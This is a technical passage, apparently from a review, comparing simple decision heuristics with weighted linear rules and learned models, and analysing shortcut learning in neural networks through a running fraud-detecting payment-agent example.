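| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% (11%) | 87% (61%) |
| Fitted rules with noncompensatory weights | not applicable | 17% (0%) |
| Pairs on which the first distinguishing cue agrees with the linear rule | 83% (49%) | 93% (77%) |
| Accuracy of the one-cue rule relative to the linear rule | 93.5% (51.4%) | 97.6% (78.9%) |

The dominance figures include pairs whose options are equivalent, where the linear rule guesses too.

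Noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of the fitted rules in 32 of the 51 datasets. But the one-cue rule still made the same choice as the linear rule on 93% of binary pairs, because the lesser cues can outweigh the leading one only if enough of them oppose it at once, which they usually don't. In a compatible theoretical result, Baucells Alibés and colleagues found that with many binary cues, simple dominance can become very rare while cumulative dominance remains fairly common. A rule that respects the order of the weights will therefore often find the best option, whatever their exact sizes.

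An average over 51 environments is weak evidence about the one in which a company will use its model, because results varied widely between environments. The lowest result came from a dataset with its original cues, where the one-cue rule reached only 51.4% of the linear rule's accuracy. The linear rule was never right on more than 98% of pairs in any of these datasets, so the one-cue rule was right on at most about half of the pairs in that one, which is no better than guessing. In another dataset, the one-cue rule was 10.6% more accurate than the linear rule.

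The better relative score on binary cues also makes the one-cue rule look slightly better than it is, because splitting the cues at the median lowered the linear rule's accuracy by five percentage points on average. Multiplying the averages gives the one-cue rule roughly 74% accuracy on the original cues and 72% on the binary ones, which suggests that the rule itself did not improve.

The one-cue rule in this study took the order and direction of its cues from the fitted linear rule. A person or a model would have to learn these another way and might get them wrong. Şimşek therefore concludes only that simple rules can succeed by imitating the linear rule.

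### Which rule suits which environment

Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, listed every comparison that could arise with three binary cues. The cues allow eight profiles, from 1-1-1 to 0-0-0, which make 28 pairs. In 19 of the pairs, one profile dominates the other, and another eight are cases of cumulative dominance. In the one remaining pair, 1-0-0 against 0-1-1, the most important cue favors the first profile and the other two cues favor the second.

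Take-the-best chooses 1-0-0. This is right if the first weight exceeds the sum of the other two and wrong if the sum is larger, so with three cues its only possible mistake is on this one pair. Hogarth and Karelaia compared it with other rules on all 28 pairs, assuming that the weighted cues fully determine the right answer:

| Rule | Noncompensatory weights | Compensatory weights |
|---|---|---|
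| Take-the-best | 100% | 96% |
| Tallying, guessing when tied | 86% | 89% |
| Tallying, with take-the-best to break ties | 96% | 100% |
| Choose the dominant option, otherwise guess | 84% | 84% |

Tallying alone does rather badly because six of the pairs are ties. Combining tallying with take-the-best does well in both environments, so it is a sensible choice when you don't know which kind you are in. With four or five cues, take-the-best also makes the fewest errors when the weights are only mildly compensatory, and the combined rules do better as the weights become more equal.

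These figures weight every pair equally, but in a real population the hard pair may be common or absent. Hogarth and Karelaia constructed one population without it, in which take-the-best made no mistakes even with compensatory weights. In another, where the hard pair came up 12 times among 16 options, accuracy fell to 80%, partly because some options also had identical cues. Putting the cues in the wrong order also lowers accuracy. With the three worst of the six possible orders, take-the-best did worse than the rule of choosing a dominant option if there is one and otherwise guessing.

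Hogarth and Karelaia examined 20 real datasets, using at most five cues in each. On average, in 67% of the pairs, either one option dominated the other (at least as good on every cue and better on at least one) or the two had identical cue values, so all the rules being compared would treat the pair the same way. On pairs held out from the fitting, choosing the dominant option where there was one and otherwise guessing was at most four to five percentage points behind the other rules. Much of the success of one-cue rules therefore comes from easy comparisons that nearly any rule would get right. Likewise, a trained model's high score on such comparisons gives little information about which cues it uses.

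The number of cues also matters. Telling N objects apart takes at least log₂N binary cues, and Gigerenzer and colleagues call information scarce if there are no more cues than that. By exhaustive counting, they found that take-the-best is more accurate than tallying in most small environments with scarce information. At the opposite extreme, tallying makes no mistakes if it can use every possible cue that is right more often than wrong, because some cues make up for the errors of others. Information about the 83 German cities was not scarce, since there were nine cues and log₂83 is about 6.4.

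People seem able to learn which kind of environment they are in. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best determined about 90% of the answers given as feedback to one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. Over time, the first group's choices fitted take-the-best more often, and the second group's fitted it less often.

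### The payment agent's cues as weights

The payment agent judges one request at a time instead of comparing two, but the same arithmetic applies. Each cue adds its weight to the total if it points to "genuine" and subtracts it if it points to "fraudulent", and the agent pays if the total is positive.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give the best possible weights for this kind of problem, a result they credit to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). A cue that is right with probability p should have the weight

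w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A cue's weight is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. If the cues are independent given the true answer, their odds multiply, so their weights add. The sender's address is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so its weight is ln 9 = 2.20. The purchase order and the writing style are each right four times for each time they are wrong, so each has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39.

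Suppose first that the agent has only the address and the purchase order. The address has a log-odds weight of 2.20 and the order 1.39, so the order can never overturn the address. Following the address alone is the best possible rule, with an accuracy of 90%, and checking the order too does not improve on it. The order does change how confident the agent should be. If the two cues agree, the odds that they are right are 36 to 1, but if they disagree, the odds in favour of the address are only 9 to 4. Checking the order is therefore still useful if the agent can pass doubtful requests to a human.

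If the writing style is added as a cue, the two lesser cues have a combined weight of 2.77, more than the address's, so the weights are no longer noncompensatory.

| Cues that point to "genuine" | Total weight | Odds that the request is genuine | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +4.97 | 144 to 1 | 29% |
| Address and one other | +2.20 | 9 to 1 | 16% |
| Order and style, but not address | +0.58 | 16 to 9 | 5% |
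| Address only | −0.58 | 9 to 16 | 5% |
| Order only or style only | −2.20 | 1 to 9 | 16% |
| None | −4.97 | 1 to 144 | 29% |

The best rule is the majority rule, which is to pay in the top three rows, and it is 92.8% accurate. It differs from the address-only rule only on the 10% of requests in the two middle rows. On those requests the majority rule is right 64% of the time and the address-only rule 36%, so the majority rule is 2.8 percentage points more accurate overall.

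Majority voting is the best rule for the payment agent, even though its cues are not equally reliable. According to *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design* (2026), unequal reliability generally makes majority voting suboptimal. But any two of the agent's cues outweigh the third, so counting votes and adding weights always lead to the same decision.

The address would have to be considerably better before the agent could safely ignore the other cues. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies how to combine answers from several language models, with each model corresponding to a cue. It proves that the best weighted combination beats the strongest model unless that model's weight is at least the sum of all the other models' weights. For the payment agent, the address meets this condition only if its validity is at least 16/17, or about 94.1%.

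### Independence and stable validities

These results require the cues to be independent given the true answer. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, showed that a linear rule is also optimal for comparing two options under this condition. They found that when cues depend on each other, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying for psychologically plausible numbers of cues and objects, though the reverse can happen.

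Dependence between cues could easily reverse the conclusion about the payment agent. Suppose the purchase order and the writing style always point the same way, perhaps because the same software generates both. Counting both would then count the same evidence twice, so together they are worth 1.39, not 2.77. The majority rule would always follow this pair and be right on 80% of requests, while the address alone would still be right on 90%.

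Votes among language models carry the same risk. Ai and colleagues' basic result assumes independent errors, although they also extend their theory to cases without that assumption. Most of the models in the car-wash study made the same mistake, so a majority vote would have produced the same wrong answer with apparently strong agreement.

The validities must also stay as they were when measured. If the validity of the address drops from 0.90 to 0.50, the address should get no weight, and the company cannot foresee that drop from the calculation above.

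### Unequal costs

So far we have assumed that paying a fraudster costs the company as much as refusing an honest supplier. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the rule for when these costs differ, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. If paying a fraudster costs four times as much as refusing an honest supplier, the agent should pay only if the odds that the request is genuine are better than 4 to 1.

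The best rules are now different, even though the cues are the same. If the agent uses only the address and the purchase order, a good address with a missing order gives odds of only 9 to 4, so it should now refuse. If it uses all three cues, it should also refuse when the order and style look right but the address does not, because odds of 16 to 9 are too low. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests, half of them genuine, counting the harm of refusing one honest supplier as one unit.

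| Rule | Frauds paid | Honest suppliers refused | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 50 | 50 | 90.0% | 250 |
| Both address and order must look genuine | 10 | 140 | 85.0% | 180 |
| Majority of three cues | 36 | 36 | 92.8% | 180 |
| Address and at least one other cue must look genuine | 18 | 68 | 91.4% | 140 |

The address-only rule is more accurate than the rule that also requires a purchase order, but it costs 70 units more. The majority rule is the most accurate of the four, but it costs no less than a rule that doesn't use writing style. An evaluator who compared only accuracy would pick the wrong rule in both cases.

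If one mistake costs r times as much as the other, the total weight the agent needs before it pays moves from zero to ln r or −ln r, depending on which mistake is worse. A single cue can then settle every case only if its weight exceeds the sum of the other weights by more than ln r. With two cues, the address outweighs the other cue by 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so following the address alone remains the best rule only while the worse mistake costs less than 2.25 times as much as the other.

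## When ignoring information improves prediction from limited data

A company that builds a payment agent has to estimate the cue weights from past requests whose true status it has checked. If it has few such requests, its estimates will be partly wrong. A rule that requires fewer estimates is less exposed to these errors, so it may predict new cases better than a rule that uses more of the information.

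Psychologists usually explained heuristics as a way for people to save effort by accepting lower accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people can sometimes gain accuracy by ignoring information, even when using it would take no extra effort. They call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that more information does harm beyond some point, not that less is always better.

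### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

When a rule is fitted separately to many samples of the same size from one environment, its predictions usually vary from sample to sample. Bias is the difference between the average of these predictions and the truth. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the unpredictable variation in the outcomes, which no rule can remove.

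Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew samples of 30 days and fitted increasingly flexible curves to them. More flexible curves fit the sampled days more closely. But as flexibility increased, the error in predicting new temperatures first fell and then rose, and a moderately flexible curve (a polynomial of degree 4) predicted best.

Another example uses an invented place whose temperatures follow a degree-3 polynomial plus noise, because separating bias from variance requires knowing the true curve. Curves of degree 1 and 2 were biased because they cannot take that shape. Curves of degree 3 and above had no bias, but the higher the degree, the more they followed the noise in each sample. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve can match the true shape.

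The payment agent faces a similar problem. Its three cues can combine in eight ways. For each combination, a flexible learner could give the answer that was most often right in training, and toss a coin if there was a tie or the combination never came up. The table compares this learner's expected accuracy on new requests with that of three simpler rules.

| Rule | 20 training examples | 100 | 500 | Unlimited |
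|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answer for each combination | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| The one cue with the best record in training | 87.0% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Sender's address, chosen in advance | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Majority of the three cues | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

With 20 examples, the flexible learner does worse than a company that decided from the start to follow the address. With 100 examples it does better. The address rule makes the same mistakes whatever the sample, so its shortfall is all bias, while the flexible learner's shortfall is all variance. (For right-or-wrong decisions the parts don't add up as neatly as in the formula, but the trade-off is similar.)

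Using a single cue doesn't protect the company from small-sample error if it must also learn which cue to use. With 20 examples, one of the weaker cues has the best record about 30% of the time. The majority rule needs no examples if the direction of each cue is known, and it happens to be the best possible rule in this environment.

### Contests between simple and complex rules

In the 1970s, Robin Dawes and other psychologists found that equal weights predicted almost as accurately as weights estimated by regression, and sometimes more accurately. Their comparison was slightly unfair because they tested regression on new data but didn't do the same for equal weights. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to predict which of two objects scores higher on a criterion, such as which of two Chicago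 high schools has the higher dropout rate.

Regression fitted the training data better than take-the-best or tallying did. On new data, both simple rules were more accurate than regression on average, and take-the-best was the most accurate of the three. It used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

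Regression is a fairly weak benchmark because it cannot represent interactions between cues. Chater and colleagues (2003) therefore used the German cities again to compare take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with remembered ones, and C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them all when the training set held up to 40% of the cities, but it fell behind with larger training sets. This seems to fit the variance argument, which predicts that flexible methods should catch up as data accumulate.

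But Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the cities, including its training cities. This favours methods that memorise their examples, and the advantage grows with the training set. Brighton (2006) repeated the comparison and tested only on cities left out of training. Take-the-best then outperformed every other method at every sample size. These included a perceptron (here much the same as logistic regression), a nearest-neighbour method that copies the answer from the most similar known case, and two programs that learn decision trees. Brighton found that this was the usual result across 20 datasets.

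Brighton's correction seems right, since a test of prediction should use new cases. But "every sample size" means only the sizes that a list of 83 cities allows. We can't infer from the result what would happen with thousands of cities, and Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that the accuracy curves of two methods can cross as the sample grows.

Simple rules have also done well in business. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The bias bias*, describe a study of how retailers can tell which customers are still active. One method was a statistical model of how often customers buy and when they drop out, fitted to 40 weeks of transactions. The other counted customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a period suggested by experienced managers, such as nine months. Over the next 40 weeks, the managers' rule was right for 83% of clothing customers, 77% of airline customers and 77% of music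 customers, compared with 75%, 74% and 77% for the statistical model.

It's harder to say in advance when a simple rule will win. For tallying against regression, Einhorn and Hogarth (1975) gave three rough conditions:

- The cues together explain no more than half of the variation in the criterion.
- There are at most ten objects for each cue.
- The cues are correlated with each other.

With three cues, the payment agent would meet the second condition only if it had 30 or fewer examples. The German cities narrowly meet it, with about nine cities per cue.

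Correlated cues give tallying an advantage over regression, because regression needs many examples to estimate how to divide the weight between two overlapping cues, and the division often makes little difference to the predictions. But tallying may not beat a single good cue. When the purchase order and the writing style always agree, the address alone still predicts better than tallying, however many examples there are.

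### Why a suitable environment does not guarantee success

Take-the-best ranks cues by their validity over all the pairs that each one separates, ignoring overlap between cues. A more elaborate version, which Gigerenzer and Brighton call greedy, ranks the remaining cues again after each choice, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. This accounts for the overlap but bases each new ranking on fewer pairs.

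On the German cities, the greedy version did worse than the ordinary one and about as badly as the other rivals. The city cues are correlated with each other, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.54, so the greedy version had real relationships to learn. But it apparently lost more accuracy through unreliable estimates than it gained by learning them.

The greedy version of take-the-best outperformed the original in an environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton built with noncompensatory weights, even though such weights suit take-the-best. With three cues, this environment has eight objects, one for each profile from 0-0-0 to 1-1-1. The first cue adds 4 to an object's criterion value, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1, so 1-0-1 scores 5 and 1-1-0 scores 6.

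The cues are uncorrelated. With all eight objects to learn from, take-the-best ranks the cues correctly and gets all 28 pairs right, so it has no bias. Its extra errors on smaller samples came from variance.

Over all the pairs, cue 2 is right on 12 of the 16 it separates and cue 3 on 10 of 16, so a small sample can reverse their ranking. Suppose the sample consists of the objects 0-0-0, 0-1-0, 1-0-0, 1-0-1 and 1-1-0. In this sample, cue 1 is right every time, cue 2 is right on four of six pairs, and cue 3 on three of four. Take-the-best therefore checks cue 3 before cue 2, which makes it misjudge two of the 28 pairs (0-0-1 against 0-1-0, and 1-0-1 against 1-1-0).

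The greedy version uses only the pairs that cue 1 leaves undecided. Among these, cue 2 is right on three out of three and cue 3 on one out of two, so the greedy version correctly ranks cue 2 above cue 3. In this environment, cue 2 is always right when cue 1 is tied, and even a small sample will show that.

Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an environment in which every cue has a validity of 1.00 and the cues are highly correlated. The ordinary version did better there, again because of variance. Proving that a heuristic suits an environment therefore shows how well it can do with unlimited data, but not how quickly it will reach that level as data accumulate. A company that finds noncompensatory weights in its records should still train the rule on the number of examples it will have in practice, then test it on new cases.

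### Heuristics as strong prior assumptions

If simple rules win by reducing variance, it may be unnecessary to ignore information completely. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make this case in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*. A prior is what a Bayesian learner assumes before seeing the data, and the stronger it is, the more data it takes to change the learner's mind. One simple way to combine the two is

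estimate = (n × value in the sample + k × value assumed beforehand) / (n + k)

where n is the number of examples and k is the strength of the prior. If k is zero, the learner believes only the sample. If k is infinite, the learner ignores the sample altogether.

Parpart and colleagues used more elaborate priors and proved that Bayesian inference reduces to tallying and take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong. For take-the-best, the prior suppresses information in the data about correlations between cues. Weakening the priors produces a range of models between the heuristics and ordinary regression. In their simulations, models in the middle of this range predicted best. They concluded that it's better to give doubtful information less weight than to ignore it, and that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment.

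This explains several of the results above. In the payment example, following the address worked with 20 examples only because the company already knew that the address was the best cue. The managers' rule for inactive customers used a period that came from their experience. When Şimşek gave the linear rule a penalty on large weights, which works like a moderately strong prior, it was slightly more accurate on average than the one-cue rule. Regression might have done better in the 1999 contest with such a penalty.

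Gigerenzer and Brighton accept part of this. They mention that ridge regression, which adds some bias by shrinking the weights, often beats unbiased methods. That leaves the question of whether the extreme version is ever the best choice. Someone who wants an intermediate model has to decide how strong to make the prior, and 20 examples give little basis for that decision. This is a reason to use a heuristic when data are very scarce, but it gets weaker as data accumulate.

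If heuristics come from assumptions about the environment, a learning system should be able to find them by itself. Binz and colleagues (2022) tested this by training neural networks on many small decision problems, so that the networks learned how to learn in a given type of environment. In their experiments on people, participants who knew how the attributes ranked in importance, but not whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome, tended to decide by one attribute. Those who knew the directions but not the ranking tended to weight the attributes equally, and those who knew neither used a weighted combination.

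In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with more realistic problems. They used a language model to generate about 7,000 problems for each of the three conditions, then trained a separate network on each set. To see which strategy a network had learned, they measured how unevenly it weighted the attributes, on a scale where 0 means equal weights.

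| Problems in the training set | Unevenness of the learned weights | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes ranked by importance | 0.34 | one attribute decides |
| Attributes all pointing the same way | 0.07 | equal weights |
| No special structure | 0.18 | weighted combination |

The researchers didn't program these strategies into the networks, but they did ask the language model for problems with this structure. "One attribute decides" also overstates the first result. With four attributes, a network that used only one would score 0.75, while weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would score 0.38. The network seems to have relied heavily on the leading attribute without ignoring the others, much like the intermediate models that Parpart and colleagues recommend.

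### Does more reasoning make language models worse?

Users can ask a language model to reason briefly or at length, so researchers can look for less-is-more effects in its reasoning. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) treats each written step of reasoning as a cue and predicts that extra steps will do harm when a model cannot estimate how reliable its own evidence is.

The prediction comes from a theorem about an agent that takes in cues one at a time and is unsure how reliable its evidence is overall. A new cue gives the agent information about the question, and also about its own reliability. Bogdan evaluates the agent by expected free energy, a measure from a theory of perception and action called active inference. On this measure, information about the question is a gain, but becoming more certain about one's own reliability is a cost. The net benefit of the k-th cue is

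ΔG(k) = I(k) − C(k)

where I is the gain and C the cost. The gain shrinks as cues accumulate, because later cues add less. If the agent is uncertain enough about its reliability, the cost overtakes the gain before the cues run out, and the agent does best to stop there.

This is a weaker defence of heuristics than it sounds. Bogdan acknowledges that the result disappears if we judge the agent by expected utility, so the theorem does not show that stopping early leads to better decisions. A company would presumably be glad to learn how reliable its cues are, and would not treat learning this as a drawback. Bogdan also proves that the agent chooses exactly as take-the-best would if the cues' log-odds weights are noncompensatory, but with such weights an agent that used every cue would make the same choices. In a simpler version of the model with yes-or-no cues, stopping after exactly one cue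 was the best policy in only 40 of 1,875 combinations of settings.

The experiment is interesting even if one rejects the theorem. Bogdan gave seven language models 45 questions. For 31 of them, the answer scored as correct was "cannot be determined". Most of these were long-range forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030, and some were about invented things. The other 14 were control questions in arithmetic and probability with definite answers. Each model answered every question five times under each of five instructions about how long to reason, for 7,875 responses in total.

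| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" on the 31 questions |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Reason in three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Reason in about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Reason in about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason with no limit | 62.1% |

Most of the drop came with the first few reasoning steps. On average, asking for any reasoning lowered the score by 12.7 percentage points on these questions and by 1.7 points on the controls. Bogdan registered the main analysis before collecting the data. After accounting for differences between models and between questions, the estimated drop was 17.3 points, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The registered threshold was 6 points.

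The harm from reasoning varied widely between models. It was clear in the three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed it, but the result was not conclusive for either model alone. Mistral 7B gave no clear result, and in Phi-3.5, the smallest model, reasoning helped. When a further check allowed the effect of reasoning to vary by question, the probability that it was harmful fell to 93.5%, just below the registered 95% threshold. None of the seven models was trained specifically to reason at length, so the result may not apply to models that are.

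It is also unclear what should count as an error. A forecaster who has thought about African trade and answers "no" has not obviously made a mistake, since "no" may be the best guess available. The experiment shows that reasoning made several models more willing to give a definite answer, which is a problem if the designers want a model to admit when a question is unsettled. But this differs from the less-is-more effect in the city contests, where the simpler rule got more answers right. The controls cannot separate the two explanations, because declining to answer was never the correct response to a control question.

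### Rare cases in large training sets

Language models learn from far more data than any method in the city contests, but variance depends on how many examples bear on a particular decision. For example, requests whose purchase order and writing style look right but whose address does not make up 5% of all requests, and 64% of them are genuine. A learner that treats these requests as a separate group will get the group wrong if most of its examples happen to be fraudulent.

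| Examples of this combination in training | Chance that most are fraudulent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 25 | 7% |
| 51 | 2% |

A million training requests would include about 50,000 with this combination, and the risk would be negligible. If a model still followed the address alone, the company could not defend that behaviour by citing scarce data and would have to look for another cause, such as a training method that favours easily found cues.

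A rare type of fraud may appear only five times in a million requests. With more cues, a larger share of cases will have rare combinations, because 20 yes-or-no cues can combine in over a million ways. For such cases, it can still be sensible to fall back on a cue that works well elsewhere. Neural networks do something like this by generalising from similar combinations instead of treating each one separately. This reduces variance but adds bias if the rare cases differ from the common ones. A network's size doesn't settle how much variance it has, and Brighton and Gigerenzer warn that the number of parameters is only a partial guide to a model's flexibility.

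Gigerenzer and Brighton also suggest that simple rules suit a world that may change in unforeseen ways. The variance argument does not support this, because it depends on new cases coming from the same environment as the training data. After a change, a simple rule keeps working only if the cue it relies on still predicts the outcome. When fraudsters took over suppliers' mailboxes, for example, the address-only rule did no better than guessing.

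Scarce data is also a weak justification for the car-wash mistake. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models often have the knowledge they need for questions of this kind but fail to use it. A model may still have had few examples to learn from, because questions in which the car itself has to make a short trip are probably rare in training text.

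## Testing whether a trained model relies on a cue more than its data justify

Even with plenty of training data, a payment agent may follow a weaker cue because that cue is easier to use. The sender's address appears at the top of every message, while checking a purchase order requires finding its number in the text and looking it up in the company's records.

By Tanaka and colleagues' definition, a shortcut stops being informative only in deployment, so a model that relies on it may be making the best possible use of its training data. But a model that follows an easier cue instead of a more predictive one makes avoidable mistakes even if deployment is just like training.

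### Measuring over-reliance

The measure of this over-reliance comes from Hermann and colleagues, who built artificial datasets in which they could vary a cue's predictivity and its availability separately. Predictivity is the share of training cases in which the cue points to the right answer. For a cue that always gives an answer, it is the same as validity. Each dataset has a shortcut cue and a core cue, and a program generates the cases in three steps:

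1. It picks the right answer y, which is +1 or −1.
2. It draws a value for each cue from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on yμₛ for the shortcut and yμ꜀ for the core cue. A positive value points to +1 and a negative value to −1.
3. It multiplies each value by an amplification factor, spreads it over 100 numbers and adds the two results together. The network receives only these 100 numbers.

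The means determine each cue's predictivity, or how often it is right. A mean of 1.28 gives 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. Amplifying a cue changes only how much of the input it takes up, not its predictivity.

To find out which cue a trained network used, the researchers tested it on 900 combinations of cue values, spaced evenly so that the cues disagreed in half of them. They then calculated

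reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ·sign(zₛ)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z꜀)| )

where n is the number of test cases, zₛ and z꜀ are the two cue values, and ŷ is 1 if the network answers +1 and 0 if it answers −1. The first sum is large if the answers go with the shortcut, and the second if they go with the core cue. A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

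Some reliance on the shortcut is usually justified, because it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore fitted linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the best possible classifier for data of this kind, and measured its reliance in the same way:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Both learned from the same inputs, so scarce data is a poor explanation for any gap between them.

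The optimal reliance depends on the setting. In most of the experiments, the two cue values had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. When the core cue has a predictivity of 90% and the shortcut 85%, the best classifier gives the core value about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut value. It is right 90.7% of the time, slightly more than the core cue alone, and its reliance is about −0.67.

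### When the easier cue wins

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue, they relied on it too heavily even when it was right only 85% of the time.

A model can over-rely on a shortcut and still prefer the core cue. One network that Hermann and colleagues use as an illustration had a shortcut bias of 0.53. If the cues are equally predictive, the optimal reliance is 0, so a network with this bias clearly prefers the shortcut. If the shortcut were 85% predictive and the core cue 90%, the same bias would put the network's reliance at about −0.14, so it would lean slightly towards the core cue while still using the shortcut far more than it should.

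The bias grew as the researchers added layers, and it depended on nonlinearity. Networks whose units only add up their weighted inputs showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative, was enough to produce it.

To explain the difference, Hermann and colleagues use a theory in which a very wide network classifies a new case by its similarity to the training cases. In a linear network, the contributions of the two cues simply add up, and the theory finds no bias towards the more available one. In a ReLU network, similarity also depends on the angle between two inputs. A strongly amplified cue largely determines that angle, so two cases that share it count as similar even if they differ on the quieter cue. For a two-layer ReLU network, the theory implies more sensitivity to the shortcut whenever

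aₛμₛ > a꜀μ꜀

where a is the amplification of each cue. By this formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of one that is right 90% of the time. The exact threshold is not reliable, because the derivation assumes very little variation within each class and simplifies the ReLU function.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for the early stages of training. A network learns the shortcut faster than the core cue if βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and the core cue in the input, and α is the share of training cases in which the shortcut agrees with the answer. A shortcut that agrees 85% of the time would have to be more than about 1.4 times as strong as the core cue to be learned faster.

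Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell waterbirds from land birds, using images whose labels matched the bird 99% of the time. The more often the labels also matched the background, the worse the networks did on birds in front of the wrong background, and their accuracy fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, turning the background grey and pretraining on a large collection of images each made the networks rely less on the background.

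It can be hard to predict which cues a model will learn easily. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents could search for information or run Python code, and some of their training questions contained irrelevant marker phrases. After training, a search-related marker raised unnecessary searches by 39.2 points on one set of maths problems. Code-related markers had little effect, although they were just as unevenly distributed in training.

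### A shortcut that hides a perfect cue

A network can fail to learn a cue that is always right. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a task where each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the answer, so the network has to combine them.

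The third number is the shortcut. It equals the right answer in a share 1 − λ of the cases, which form the majority group, and differs from it in the remaining share λ, which form the minority group. The other numbers are noise. Because the XOR rule never fails, the best classifier would ignore the shortcut, so any reliance on it is bias.

LaBonte and Muthukumar follow a two-layer ReLU network that receives a fresh batch of cases at every training step. Learning goes through three phases:

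- In a very short first phase, each neuron's incoming weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its outgoing weight. After that, every neuron pushes the answer in the direction of the shortcut.
- The shortcut weights then grow exponentially, and the network soon decides nearly every case by the shortcut. The XOR weights also grow, but they start far behind.
- The third phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confident about the majority cases, so they contribute little to further updates. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all. Only the minority cases still show that the network's rule is wrong, and there are too few of them to change it.

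Without a shortcut, such a network can learn XOR from roughly d examples times a power of log d, as Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem says that with the shortcut present, about the same number of examples leads to

majority accuracy ≥ 1 − d⁻ᶜ and minority accuracy ≤ d⁻ᶜ

with probability at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ, where c is a positive constant. As inputs get longer, majority accuracy therefore tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0.

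The theorem holds only if the share of exceptions to the shortcut is much smaller than 1/log d, which means it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. The analysis of the first two phases does not need this condition, so a network will learn the shortcut first even if exceptions are fairly common, but it may not keep relying on the shortcut.

In simulations with 100 numbers per input, some neurons learned XOR once exceptions were common enough, while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also give a formula for how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut in a single idealised neuron. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes nearly five times as long when exceptions are cut from 10% to 1% of cases, and about 32 times as long when they are cut to 0.1%. One neuron is too simple to predict real training times,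 but the formula suggests why rare exceptions may have no visible effect on a model that trains for a limited time.

### Where other accounts differ

Hermann and colleagues found linear networks nearly free of bias. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that linear networks can also depend too much on a shortcut if the training data form clusters of unequal size. In a typical bird dataset, 95% of the birds have a matching background, so each class has one large cluster and one small one. Suppose the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster's influence on the trained network is then

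w = π / (σ² + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With no variance, every cluster has the same influence. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data has an influence of 0.49, and one holding 2.5% has an influence of 0.05. Hermann and colleagues' theory assumed that this variance was small, which may be why it did not show the effect.

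The two papers also use different standards. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the linear rule that best fits the training data by squared error, so any linear rule that fits the data well will depend heavily on the large clusters. Little of this dependence is shortcut bias if the baseline is the best linear rule, but if the baseline is the best rule of any kind, the network may be biased because it is linear.

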